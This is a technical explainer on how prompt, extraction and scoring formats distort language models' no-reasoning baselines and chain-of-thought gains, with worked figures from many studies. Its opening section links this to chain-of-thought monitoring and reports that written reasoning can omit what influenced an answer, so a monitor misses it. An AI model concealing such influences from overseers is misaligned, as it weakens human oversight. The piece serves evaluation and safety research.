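# How prompt and answer formats distort no-reasoning baselines for language models

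## What a no-reasoning baseline measures and where the format enters

A large language model can answer a question directly or write out its reasoning first, which is called a *chain of thought* (CoT). A *direct answer* has no reasoning before it, either in the visible reply or in a hidden thinking channel. A model's *no-reasoning baseline* is its accuracy on a set of questions when it answers directly. The *CoT gain* is its accuracy on the same questions with chain of thought minus that baseline, in percentage points. A model that solves 90% of a set of word problems with reasoning and 30% without it has a CoT gain of 60 points. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) made an early comparison of this kind in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*.

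The CoT gain is useful in AI safety as well as for raising scores. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that written reasoning gives overseers a chance to notice a model's intent to misbehave. They distinguish tasks that a model can only do by reasoning in writing from tasks where it tends to write out reasoning but doesn't need to. In the first kind, some of the reasoning must appear in the text, where a person or a monitoring program can read it. In the second, the model may have already computed its answer before writing the reasoning. A large CoT gain is the natural evidence that a task needs written reasoning.

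The architecture of language models gives a reason to expect such tasks. A model handles text as *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. In one *forward pass*, the network runs once on the text so far and produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. In a Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, results from the late layers can get back to the early layers only as written tokens, so a single pass can perform only a limited number of consecutive steps. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) calculate upper bounds of 4,490 consecutive simple operations for the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models and 11,662 for the largest, each at its maximum text length. These bounds don't show how many operations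 a given exam question takes, so researchers have to find that out by experiment.

A direct numerical answer also allows a little more serial computation than a letter does, though far less than a paragraph of working. A letter such as B is normally one token, so a direct answer to a multiple-choice question takes one forward pass. The number 1854 may take two or more tokens, with a pass for each, and the pass that produces the last digit has the earlier digits as input.

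In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) count the chain of thought as necessary for an answer if the model, without it, gives that answer a probability below 0.01, measured from the token probabilities of the answer choices. Reasoning that meets this rule can still omit something that influenced the answer. On a hard medical-diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct responses that met the rule, and the reasoning almost never mentioned it. Even the weaker conclusion, that the model could not have answered without writing, holds only if the no-reasoning figure is sound. That figure can be low because the model cannot work out the answer or because of a *format artifact*, a change in measured accuracy that comes from how the researcher requests the answer, how the model emits it or how a program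 reads it.

### One question through four stages

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses a grade-school science question as an illustration. Which material mainly makes up Earth's core: (A) basalt, (B) iron, (C) magma or (D) quartz? The correct answer is B. Four stages separate the model's knowledge of geology from its score on the question, and the format can distort the result at each one.

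The prompt contains the question and the options, usually an instruction, and sometimes *few-shot examples*, which are solved questions placed before the one the model has to answer. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026), the direct condition instructs the model to "give only the final answer without explanation", while the CoT condition requires step-by-step reasoning in at most 120 words. Both require the same closing line, "Answer:" followed by the letter or number, so one rule can be used to read both kinds of reply. A third condition keeps the CoT instruction word for word but forces the reply to open with "Answer:", which removes the room for reasoning without changing the request.

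The experimenter must next choose what output to collect. One option is *label scoring*, in which the model writes nothing. The experimenter runs one forward pass over the prompt, looks up the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token, and takes the most probable letter as the model's answer. Suppose B gets 0.20, C gets 0.11, A and D get 0.06 between them, and the word "The" gets 0.45. Label scoring returns B, even though the model would most likely have begun a sentence if it had been allowed to write.

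A related method drops the letters and compares the probabilities of the option texts ("basalt", "iron" and so on) after the word "Answer:". Evaluators still score options by probability, for example in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026). But many commercial interfaces hide the probabilities, so outside evaluators have to let the model write its answer.

In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) tested the open model GPT-NeoX-20B on ARC-Easy, the source of the question about Earth's core. The model scored 72.4% when they compared option texts and 26.5%, about what guessing would give, when they used the exam-style format with lettered options. Based on an exploratory analysis of the model's completions on related tests, they attributed such chance-level scores to a failure to follow the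 format. Neither test used written reasoning. A researcher who had only the lower score, and then saw the model do well with a chain of thought, would have concluded that grade-school science needs written reasoning.

If the model writes a reply, a rule or program called the *extractor* has to find the answer in it. (*To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) gives the prompt and the extractor separate symbols in its notation for such experiments.) The reply "B" is easy to extract. "Iron makes up most of the core" is correct, but an extractor that looks for a letter finds nothing in it. "A good candidate is iron" is worse, because a crude extractor may take the opening word for option A. The *readable-answer rate* is the share of outputs in which the extractor finds an answer, right or wrong. A reply with no letter lowers this rate, but a misread reply does not.

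The last stage is scoring. A right answer earns one point and a wrong answer none, but papers differ in how they score an unreadable answer. *Intention Collapse* (2026) marks it wrong and reports the readable-answer rate beside the accuracy, so that readers can spot format problems. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) awards 0.25 on four-option questions, on the ground that an unusual prompt probably caused the failure. *MMMU* (2023), a benchmark of questions about images, picks an option at random for multiple-choice questions and marks open questions wrong. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) leaves unreadable answers out of the accuracy. The choice of rule mattered little there, since a hand check of 500 responses found that the extractor had failed on 1.3%, but it matters a great deal when a third of the answers are unreadable.

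### The bookkeeping

A short formula keeps track of this:

measured accuracy = r·c + (1 − r)·g

Here r is the readable-answer rate, c is the accuracy among readable answers, and g is the average credit the scorer gives to an unreadable answer. *Turkish MMLU Pro* (Bayram, 2026) reports a pilot of 100 ten-option questions per model. One very small model gave a readable direct answer to 28 of them and got 28.6% of those right. With no credit for the rest, its score was 0.28 × 0.286, or 8%. That is below the 10% expected from guessing, even though its accuracy on readable answers was well above 10%.

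To see what the formula does to a CoT gain, take an invented example. A model's direct answers have r = 0.60 and c = 0.80. With chain of thought it has r = 0.98 and c = 0.85. If unreadable answers earn nothing, the direct score is 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48 and the CoT score is 0.98 × 0.85 = 0.833. The measured gain is about 35 points, although accuracy on readable answers differs by 5. Other rulings on the same outputs give other gains:

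| Treatment of unreadable answers | Direct | CoT | CoT gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong (g = 0) | 48.0% | 83.3% | 35.3 points |
| Quarter credit (g = 0.25) | 58.0% | 83.8% | 25.8 points |
| Leave out | 80.0% | 85.0% | 5.0 points |

Leaving unreadable answers out sets g equal to c, which assumes that the model would have done as well on the lost items as on the others. The last row is therefore not necessarily the true gain, nor the first an artifact. The lost items may well be harder, since a model that is unsure may hedge, start explaining despite the instruction, or name two options. In the invented example, the 40% of direct answers that were unreadable might all have been right or all have been wrong, so the direct accuracy lies between 48% and 88%. The CoT accuracy, with only 2% missing, lies between 83.3% and 85.3%. The gain could therefore be anything from about −5 to 37 points,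 and narrowing that range requires inspecting the unreadable replies or doing a new run in a better format.

Some evidence suggests that replies to harder questions are more often unreadable. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), the extraction rule failed on 0.1% of the replies of Apertus 70B, an open model, to the harder set of ARC science questions, and on 21.2% of its replies to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. For Llama-3 8B, the failure rates were 0.1% and 25.2%. However, the benchmarks differ in more than difficulty, and one small model in the same table shows the reverse, with failure rates of 97.6% on ARC and 83.0% on GPQA. The pattern is therefore a reason to be cautious about c, but it can't be used to correct c.

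The formula also cannot separate format damage from ignorance under label scoring. One of the letters always has the highest probability, so r is 1 by construction, and all the damage lowers c, just as ignorance would. For example, counting unreadable answers would not have revealed the problem behind GPT-NeoX-20B's 26.5%.

### Which way the gain moves

A fault that takes the same number of points from both conditions, such as a bad answer key that takes 4 points from each, lowers both scores but leaves the gain unchanged. A fault that loses the same share of answers in both conditions shrinks the gain. When r and g are equal in the two conditions, g cancels and the measured gain is r times the difference in c. With r = 0.60 in both conditions of the invented example, the gain would shrink from 5 points to 3. It could rise to 35 only if the fault fell mainly on one condition.

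Failures to extract an answer often affect the no-reasoning and chain-of-thought conditions unequally, because the two produce different kinds of text. *ProtStructQA* (2026), a test of reasoning about protein structures, reports how often its software could not recover a usable answer from a reply. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the rate was 23.9% under the standard prompt and 13.4% with chain of thought. If lost answers score zero, this difference inflates the measured gain from chain of thought. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the rates were 64.8% and 68.4%, so the same scoring would understate the gain.

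Long replies give an extractor more chances to fail, so chain of thought can easily be the side that suffers. In *Learning to Look* (2026), a pretrained vision-language model scored 8.9% on MMMU under the evaluation software's default rule, largely because the rule could not parse the model's chains of thought. A fixed sequence of better rules, applied to the same saved replies, gave 55.1%. Set against a sound direct score, the first figure would have suggested that reasoning ruins the model. (It was at least suspiciously low. MMMU's own rule, with its random pick for unreadable answers, would have pulled the score towards chance and made the fault harder to notice.)

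Token limits can do the same. Bayram ran ten models with thinking switched on and a limit of 4,096 tokens. One model, with about 2 billion parameters, scored 16% when answering directly and 15% with thinking, which looks like no gain. But 80 of its 100 thinking replies hit the limit, and only 20 contained a readable answer, of which 15 were correct. The gain is −1 point if the lost answers count as wrong and +59 points if they are excluded. Neither figure is very reliable, because the model presumably finished in time on the questions that needed the least working.

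The direct score can also be too high. An older scorer that Bayram kept for comparison fell back on text similarity when its main rule failed, which could turn a wrong letter into the correct option. Across 22 models, it added between 2 and 13 points to the direct scores. Direct scores may also be too high because a model reasons before answering. The prompt in the same pilot asked for one letter and no explanation, with thinking switched off, yet one model produced recorded reasoning in 84 of its 100 replies. Another showed only short answers and no reasoning trace but generated an average of 266 tokens per question, and it is unclear from the count alone whether those tokens contained reasoning. If they did, and the reasoning helped, that model's no-reasoning baseline is too high and its CoT gain too small, even though every answer was readable.

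## Scoring a letter immediately after asking for step-by-step reasoning

An evaluator can sharply lower the direct score by asking for step-by-step reasoning and then scoring the answer letter before the model has written any. Li, Qiu and Xu (2026) call this *CoT-prefix scoring* in *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision-Language Models*. They describe it as a common shortcut in multiple-choice evaluation, though they don't count how many evaluations use it. The mistake is easy to make because an evaluator only has to switch to a chain-of-thought prompt and leave the software on label scoring.

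The experimenters compared three conditions on the same questions. In Direct, the prompt ended after the options, and they applied label scoring. In CoT-prefix, they added the sentence "Let me think step by step." to the prompt and still applied label scoring immediately. Free CoT used the same prompt as CoT-prefix, but the model wrote out its reasoning and an extractor then looked for the chosen option. CoT-prefix therefore differed from Direct only in the added sentence, and from Free CoT only in the output that the experimenters collected.

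The main model was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba with about 7 billion parameters that accepts images and text. On the 4,241 test questions of ScienceQA, a set of school science questions with two to five options, it scored 80.76% in Direct and 45.48% in CoT-prefix. It scored 75.24% in Free CoT, counting 215 unreadable replies as wrong. Even if all 215 had been right, the score would have been 80.3%, still below Direct, so this run gives no evidence that written reasoning helps on ScienceQA.

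The CoT gain is −5.5 points when unreadable replies are counted as wrong. A researcher who used the CoT-prefix score as the no-reasoning baseline would report a gain of 29.8 points and conclude that school science questions require written reasoning. The comparison would look well controlled, because the two prompts have identical wording and only the written reasoning is missing. A researcher who mistook the CoT-prefix score for a chain-of-thought score would report that reasoning lowers the score by 35.3 points.

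The experiment described earlier that kept its CoT instruction but forced the reply to open with "Answer:" is less prone to this fault, because an answer naturally follows that word. Li and colleagues found that endings such as "Answer:" did well under immediate scoring.

### Predictions collapse onto the first option

In CoT-prefix, the model chose option A on 94.08% of the questions. To test whether the content of option A explained this, Li and colleagues shuffled the option texts five ways and scored the model again. Averaged over the shuffles, it chose the first option 51.71% of the time in Direct and 93.54% of the time in CoT-prefix. The correct answer came first on 40.0% of the shuffled questions (just over half of ScienceQA's questions have only two options), so always picking the first option would have scored 40.0%. The model's CoT-prefix accuracy was 45.78%, less than 6 points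 higher. Its 51.71% rate of choosing the first option in Direct is also above 40.0%, a milder case of the selection bias that models show under ordinary prompts.

This control cannot show whether the model favours the letter A or the first position. The shuffle moved the option texts but not the letters, so A always labelled the first option, and either preference would have produced the same choices. Separating the two requires varying letters and positions independently. If the options were labelled C, A, B in that order, for example, a model that favoured the letter A would choose the second option, and a model that favoured the first position would choose the first.

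The size of the drop depended on the wording of the added sentence. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a trained probe, which is explained below.

| Ending of the prompt | Label scoring | First option chosen | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Direct) | 80.76% | 52.30% | 84.27% |
| "Reasoning:" | 77.18% | 56.17% | 82.60% |
| "Let's reason step by step." | 52.77% | 85.76% | 79.89% |
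| "Let's solve this step by step." | 52.49% | 86.49% | 79.96% |
| "Let's think step by step." | 49.19% | 90.10% | 79.86% |
| "Let me think step by step." | 45.56% | 94.08% | 78.94% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the damage grows with how strongly an ending invites a long continuation. The small effect of "Reasoning:" fits that conclusion, but their only measure of how strongly an ending does this is the drop itself, and the other four endings are nearly the same sentence.

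On the 2,017 questions with images, they also found that the added sentence raised the combined probability of tokens that often open an explanation, such as "First", "Let" and "The", from 3.7% to 14.9%. The combined probability of the option letters fell about fourteen-fold, to 1.5 × 10⁻⁹. The correct letter's average rank among all possible next tokens went from 5,251 to 26,562.

A working model should shift this way after an instruction to explain. The shift also can't be the whole problem, because the letters' combined probability was already only about 2 × 10⁻⁸ in Direct, where label scoring still gave 80.76%. *Reasoning Theater* (2026), a study of what models already believe while they are still writing their reasoning, guards against scoring such unlikely tokens. It used the forced-answer prompts that most often made the model continue immediately with a letter, and it used a letter's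 score only if the letter was among the 20 most probable next tokens. Judging by the average ranks, which a few extreme questions may inflate, that rule would probably have excluded much of the ScienceQA run, even in Direct.

Rescaling the letters' probabilities so that they add up to 1 does not fix the problem. Label scoring already ignores all the other tokens, so rescaling cannot change any answer. If A has a probability of 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ and B has 1 × 10⁻¹⁰, rescaling turns them into 80% and 20%, and A is still the answer.

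The added sentence also changed how probability was divided among the letters. On a fixed set of 200 questions, the correct letter's probability barely changed when the correct option came first but fell sharply when that option came later. On one question where C was correct, C had a probability of 0.904 in Direct, while A had 0.980 in CoT-prefix. These figures must be shares of the letters' total probability, since that total was so small. When the model wrote out its reasoning on the same question, it answered C.

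Scoring letters rather than option texts also affects the results. When Li and colleagues compared the length-adjusted probabilities of the full option texts, the model scored 52.32% in Direct and 55.41% in CoT-prefix. The added sentence no longer lowered the score, but the Direct score was 28 points lower than with letters. For GPT-NeoX-20B on ARC-Easy, scoring option texts worked and scoring letters failed, so neither method is reliable by default.

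### Where the collapse is larger, smaller or absent

The same model did even worse on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams. Its accuracy fell from 82.48% to 28.47%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The 3-billion-parameter version of the model fell from 79.02% to 46.73%. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open model from a different family, lost only 3.07 points on the ScienceQA questions with images, from 66.14% to 63.06%, and chose the first option on 46.80% of them.

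Li and colleagues suggest that the effect is strongest when a question has few options. Their evidence is that the 3-billion-parameter model lost 26.9 points on ScienceQA questions with two options, 28.4 on those with three and 14.2 on those with four. But the same model lost 32.3 points on AI2D, so the number of options can't be the main explanation.

On MMBench, a broad test of image understanding, the added sentence raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 93.31% to 99.11%. This exception is doubtful because Qwen, the Alibaba team that built the model, reports only 82.6% on the English test set of MMBench version 1.1. Part of the difference may come from the scoring rule. The standard procedure in *MMBench* (2023) presents each question several times with shuffled options and gives credit only if the model is right every time, whereas Li and colleagues score each item separately.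 That could explain the Direct score of 93%, but not why a sentence that sharply lowers label-scoring accuracy on AI2D would raise it to nearly 100% on MMBench. Defaulting to the first option would have this effect only if the correct option nearly always came first. Li and colleagues give no first-option rate for MMBench, so the cause remains unknown.

### What a trained probe recovers

A low label score could mean that the model no longer has the answer after the added sentence, or that it has the answer but the letters' scores don't reflect it. To distinguish between these, Li and colleagues examined the model's *hidden state*, a list of numbers at each position in the text that each layer updates in turn. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the list has 3,584 numbers, and the output layer stores the same number of weights for every token in the vocabulary. The output layer multiplies each number in the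 hidden state by the token's corresponding weight and adds up the products. A higher sum gives the token a higher probability. The hidden state might therefore contain the answer in a form that the weights for A, B and C don't turn into a higher score for the correct letter.

A *linear probe* tests for this by replacing the stored weights with new ones. Li and colleagues ran the model on the ScienceQA training questions that have images, in the CoT-prefix format, and saved the final layer's hidden state at the last position of each prompt. They then fitted five sets of 3,584 weights (about 18,000 in total), one set for each possible option, to give the correct option the highest score, while keeping the language model itself fixed. They used the validation questions to choose the best version of the probe and applied it to the full test set, which includes text-only questions that the probe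 wasn't trained on. They trained a second probe of the same size on hidden states from Direct.

With the CoT prefix, the probe reached 78.94%, compared with 45.48% for label scoring. With the Direct prompt, the probe reached 84.27%, compared with 80.76% for label scoring, so a trained probe adds 3.5 points even without the CoT prefix. The CoT-prefix probe should therefore be compared with the Direct probe, and it scored about 5 points lower. The added sentence either removed some information or left it in a form that a linear probe misses. To check whether the readout simply exploited how often each letter is correct, Li and colleagues shuffled the hidden states among the questions. Accuracy fell from 86.25% to 33.75%, about what guessing would give.

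They also retrained the model's output layer on 3,000 examples, using a small set of added weights and keeping every other layer frozen. CoT-prefix accuracy rose from 45.48% to 70.90%, while Direct accuracy barely changed (from 80.76% to 80.60%). This again suggests that most of the fault lies in the last step, but it is not independent of the probe result, because both methods used correct answers to other questions to learn how to read the hidden state.

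Removing one sentence raised the model's score on the same questions from 45.48% to 80.76%. This is enough to show that the lower score is a format artifact, even without either result. The probe tests the narrower claim that the answer was still in the hidden state after the sentence. But on a task where every direct format gives a poor score, a probe may be the only sign that the model had worked out the answer, so its weaknesses would matter.

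The main weakness is that a successful probe shows only that a program outside the model can learn to decode the answer. The model may not use that information, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Two other studies give more direct evidence of what the model does with it.

Yan, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, used much less fitting. They gave models from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family logic problems whose answers were "true", "false" or "unknown", and compared the probabilities of the three answers without asking for any reasoning. On one set of 1,000 problems with unfamiliar vocabulary, the 9-billion-parameter model's scores favoured "unknown" 999 times, so its accuracy was 33.3%. A probe on its hidden states got 83.0%. Yan and colleagues then added one constant to every score for "true" and another to every score for "false". They chose the constants on other problems,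 without using the correct answers, so that the model would choose each of the three answers equally often.

In one problem where "true" was correct, the raw scores were −6.18 for "false", −5.89 for "true" and −3.49 for "unknown". Adding 1.55 to the score for "false" and 3.25 to the score for "true" raised them to −4.63 and −2.64, so "true" scored highest. Across the 1,000 problems, accuracy rose to 60.2%.

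The constants are the same for every problem, so any improvement over guessing must come from differences already in the model's scores. This makes the correction a stricter test than a probe, although it relies on knowing that the three answers are equally common. The correction also recovers less than the probe (60.2% against 83.0%), which suggests that much of what the probe decodes never reached the model's answer scores in usable form. Elsewhere the gain from the constants ranged from about 5 points, for a smaller model on the same problems, to 34 points. Li and colleagues report no such correction for CoT-prefix scoring, where constants that offset the preference for A would be a natural test.

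The second study, by Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, reads the hidden state at almost the same point in the prompt, the colon after "Let's think step by step:". They used five models of up to 9 billion parameters on four tasks with two possible answers. From a set of training questions, they averaged the hidden states that came before a final "yes" and those that came before a final "no", and took the difference between the averages as a direction. On new questions, they measured how closely the hidden state at the colon aligned with this direction. In most cases this predicted the answer that the model would give after its reasoning, with an AUC above 0.9. (AUC is the chance that a random "yes" case gets a higher value than a random "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing.)

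They then added multiples of the direction to the hidden states while the model wrote its reasoning. Its final answers flipped more often than when they added random directions of the same length. This shows that the direction can change the model's answer, which a probe alone could not show. But they added the direction at every token of the reasoning, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the hidden state at the colon. The predictions were also worst on Logical Deduction, with AUCs between 0.69 and 0.88. Chain of thought helped most on that task, raising Google's Gemma 2 9B from 65.4% to 89.6%. One would expect this pattern if such directions pick up answers that the model has already reached.

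On some tasks, a probe can't predict the answer better than guessing before the reasoning starts. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B artificial puzzles that it solved 98.7% of the time with written reasoning. A probe at the end of the prompt found the eventual answer 17.8% of the time, compared with 18.0% for guessing. Their main finding is that during the reasoning, the hidden state mostly held the word the model was about to write. Just before the model first named a wrong candidate, a probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time but the final answer only 22.1% of the time. (In another setup, with a different model and a more powerful probe on MMLU exam questions, the final answer was easier to read than the candidate.) Li and colleagues' probe is less open to this confusion between the next word and the final answer, since the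 model was almost certain not to write a letter next. The problem is more serious for experiments that take hidden states from the middle of a chain of thought.

### Rotating the hidden state of a direct prompt

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, report what looks like much stronger evidence for unread answers. By changing one hidden state in a direct prompt, they raised the mean accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, from 46% to 85% over 25 tasks. With chain of thought the model scores 69% on the same tasks. Qwen 2.5 7B rose from 52% to 86%, against 77% with chain of thought. Whether the direct prompt already held the answers depends on how they found the change to make, which they did separately for each question:

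1. The model answers the question with a chain of thought, and the experimenters save its hidden state at every token it writes, about 185 per question for Llama.
2. They give the model the same question with an instruction to show no steps. They overwrite the last hidden state of this prompt with one of the saved states and let the model continue, and they repeat this for every saved state.
3. They check each resulting answer against the answer key. A saved state is "recovering" if the answer was right and "failed" if it was wrong or unreadable. For Llama, 17% of the states recover the answer on average.
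4. They average the recovering states and subtract half the average of the failed states. They then rotate the direct prompt's last hidden state, without changing its length, until it points in the resulting direction, and let the model reply.

The table gives Llama's results for several versions of the fourth step.

| Last hidden state of the direct prompt | Accuracy | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
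| Unchanged | 46% | 1 |
| Rotated a quarter of the way to the question's own direction | 54% | 1 |
| Rotated halfway | 71% | 5 |
| Rotated all the way | 85% | 19 |
| Rotated to the average direction for the task | 46% | 8 |
| Rotated to the average of the question's failed states | 9% | 4 |
| (Chain-of-thought prompt, for comparison) | 69% | 197 |

The third step uses the correct answer to the same question on which accuracy is then measured. If the answer to a true-or-false question is "true", any saved state that pushes the model towards "true" counts as recovering, whatever the reason for the push, and the average of such states will probably push towards "true" as well. The results for the true-or-false task Boolean Expressions are consistent with this. Llama scored 58% with the plain direct prompt, 100% with each question's own direction and 7% with the failed states. Guessing would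 give 50%, so unless most of the replies behind the 7% were unreadable, the failed states pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Directions that push towards a particular answer would largely cancel out when averaged over a task with both answers, which is consistent with the average direction's score of 54%.

Mehrafarin and Konstas treat the failed states as a matched control because they come from the same chain and layer. The comparison shows that sorting the states matters, but the sorting uses the answer key. A more informative control would be to pick a wrong answer in advance, build a direction from the states that lead to it, and count how often the model then gives that answer. If it did so about 85% of the time, the original result would show how easy the model is to steer but little about what it had worked out.

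The saved states also come from a run in which the model had already written part of its solution. Han and colleagues found that a probe could read the final answer 18.2% of the time sixteen tokens before the model first wrote it in its conclusion, and 85.7% of the time one token before. A state taken from late in a chain may therefore bring in an answer that took hundreds of forward passes to compute. Even if a direction makes the model produce the right answer, the forward pass on the direct prompt may not have computed it.

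On harder tasks, the rotated model writes a short chain of thought before it answers, even though the prompt forbids showing steps. It wrote an average of 39 tokens on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and 55 on Multistep Arithmetic. In one reply it added 21 and 50 before it gave 71. These results can't serve as a no-reasoning baseline, but they are good evidence that the usual chains are longer than they need to be, since Llama writes 179 tokens on GSM8K when told to reason and scores about the same. When the rotation was small enough to keep replies to about one token, Llama gained 8 points over the direct prompt and Qwen gained 4. Those gains still depend on the answer key, though a weaker rotation may also understate what a full one could do in one token.

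The method builds on an earlier experiment that shows more directly how much the writing contributes. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, overwrote the same hidden state in GSM8K prompts and sorted the replies by form. Llama was right 62.5% of the time when it responded with full reasoning, but only 10.8% of the time when it gave just a final answer, hardly better than the 8.7% it scored with no intervention. The two groups may differ in other ways, since the model's own behaviour determined which group a reply fell into. Still, the saved states seem to have helped mainly by getting the model to reason in writing.

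The same study found that at least one saved state led to the right answer on 99.5% of the questions, though a typical question had well over 2,000 combinations of token and layer to try. When Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced states that had worked with random states of the same length, 20.7% of the attempts still succeeded, so some of the recoveries did not depend on the chain.

If the model had already worked out most answers during the direct prompt's pass and merely failed to express them, it should be possible to find the right rotation without a chain of thought or an answer key. Mehrafarin and Konstas tried using the average direction for each task, built from the same questions they tested it on, and this left mean accuracy at 46%. The clearest exceptions were GSM8K, where Llama's accuracy rose from 9% to 32%, and Multistep Arithmetic, where it rose from almost nothing to 48%. The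 model needs to write steps on these tasks, so the part of the direction that questions share may do little more than push it to start writing. They also trained a program to predict each question's direction from the direct prompt alone, but accuracy stayed at the level of the plain direct prompt. They call this a first attempt, and a better predictor might succeed. So far, the large gains have come only from directions built with the question's own chain of thought and its correct answer.

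## A space before the answer letter and options before the question

Label scoring can lower a model's score even when the prompt asks for only a letter, because the experimenter must still decide where to put a space. In *Mind the Gap*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense (2025) measured how much this decision matters for 15 open models.

A tokenizer usually joins a space to the letter or word after it. In Llama 3.1's vocabulary, "D" is token 35, and " D", with a leading space, is token 423.

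Multiple-choice prompts often end with "Answer:", and the space before the answer letter can belong to the prompt or the answer without changing how the finished line looks. Some evaluators put the space in the prompt and compare the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" (the letter tokens). Others end the prompt at the colon and compare " A", " B", " C" and " D" (the space-letter tokens). Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found both conventions in published work. The original paper on MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 fields, used space-letter tokens, while several later studies used letter tokens. Lighteval, evaluation software from the company Hugging Face, handles the space differently depending on the dataset.

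The letter token without a space matches the label in the prompt, where each option normally starts a line, as in "D." But a tokenizer turns the ordinary text "Answer: D" into a colon followed by " D", so training mostly uses the token with the space. The OLMES standard of Gu and colleagues aims for both advantages by putting a space before every label in the list, so that the label in the prompt is also " D".

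Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tried that list as one of their prompt variations. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU.

| Labels in the option list | Scoring "D" | Scoring " D" |
|---|---|---|
| Without a space | 61.47% | 63.93% |
| With a space | 61.89% | 63.25% |

The space-letter token scored higher with both lists. Matching the list to the answer did not help, and in each column the matching list scored slightly lower than the other. At least for this model, the score seems to depend on whether the sequence after the colon is familiar.

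### Small average effects and a few large ones

The main experiment used all 14,042 MMLU test questions, with no solved examples in the prompt. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, so a second run would give the same answers. They compared the conventions with McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that a model gets right under one convention and wrong under the other, to determine whether the split was too uneven to be plausibly due to chance.

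All 15 models scored higher with the space-letter token. The gains ranged from 0.11 to 2.46 points, averaged about 1 point, and were statistically significant for 13 models. One of the 13 was GPT Neo 2.7B, which rose from 23.65% to 24.39%. Guessing would give about 25%, so its gain shows only that the token changed the model's guesses.

A change of about one point in a model's score can reorder a ranking. With the letter token, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct came first with 82.31%, ahead of Qwen 2.5 72B with 81.93%. With the space-letter token, Qwen led by 83.24% to 82.60%.

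On five other multiple-choice benchmarks, the space-letter token gave the higher score in 74 of 75 combinations of model and benchmark and tied in the other. Some gains were large. Qwen 2.5 72B gained 11.7 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 63.3% to 75.0%. (The text of *Mind the Gap* attributes this gain to HellaSwag, a test of choosing the best continuation, but the full results show a rise there of only 76.7% to 78.0%.) Llama 3.1 70B gained 9.8 points on TruthfulQA, and Gemma 3 4B gained 9.6 on HellaSwag. The size of the gain on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to its size on another, even for the same model.

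The choice of token also affects how closely a model's probabilities match its accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues sorted each model's answers into ten groups by the probability the model gave them, then compared that probability with the share of correct answers in each group. For Llama 3.1 8B, the space-letter token reduced the average gap from 2.58 to 0.50 percentage points. A rule based on a probability threshold, such as the one Bürger and colleagues use to decide whether a chain of thought was necessary, may therefore produce different results under the two conventions.

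### The CoT gain of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU

For one model, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B (before any training to follow instructions), Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also report scores with five solved examples and with chain of thought.

| Condition | Scoring "D" | Scoring " D" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, no examples | 61.47% | 63.93% | 2.46 |
| Direct, five examples | 63.90% | 65.78% | 1.88 |
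| Chain of thought | 69.64% | 70.11% | 0.47 |

The CoT gain over the direct score without examples is 8.17 points with the letter token (69.64 − 61.47) and 6.18 points with the space-letter token (70.11 − 63.93). About a quarter of the larger gain therefore came from the position of a space.

The gain shrinks because the space matters mainly for direct answers. With chain of thought, including the space in the letter's token made no statistically significant difference. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues find this reasonable, since picking out the answer is easier once the reasoning is written out. They also report calibration for that condition, so they evidently scored the letters' probabilities after the reasoning. Unreadable replies therefore can't account for the pattern.

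Five solved examples raise the direct score further, to 65.78%, which reduces the gain from CoT to 4.33 points. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues neither print the CoT prompt nor say whether it included examples. If it had five, 4.33 points is the fair comparison, and the 6.18-point gain includes some benefit from the examples. If it had none, 6.18 is the fairer figure, because only the direct prompt had examples in the comparison that gives 4.33. Reasoning raised the score in either case, but by half to three-quarters of what the first calculation suggests.

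### Options before the question

Moving the question had a much larger effect than moving the space. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put the options before the question, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 61.47% to 44.52% with the letter token and from 63.93% to 48.02% with the space-letter token. Shuffling the options barely changed the average. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues give no CoT score for the options-first prompt, so these figures don't show how much CoT would help with that order. Subtracting 44.52% from the CoT score of 69.64% would give a gain of 25 points, but the two prompts probably differ in the order of question and options as well as in reasoning.

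The likely cause is *causal attention*, which means that each layer updates the hidden state at a position using only information from that position and earlier ones. If the question about Earth's core comes first, the model can use it when processing the word "iron". If the options come first, the hidden states for "iron" are the same whether the question is about Earth's core or about rust. The last position in the prompt can still draw on everything before it, but it has to compare the question with four options that were processed without it.

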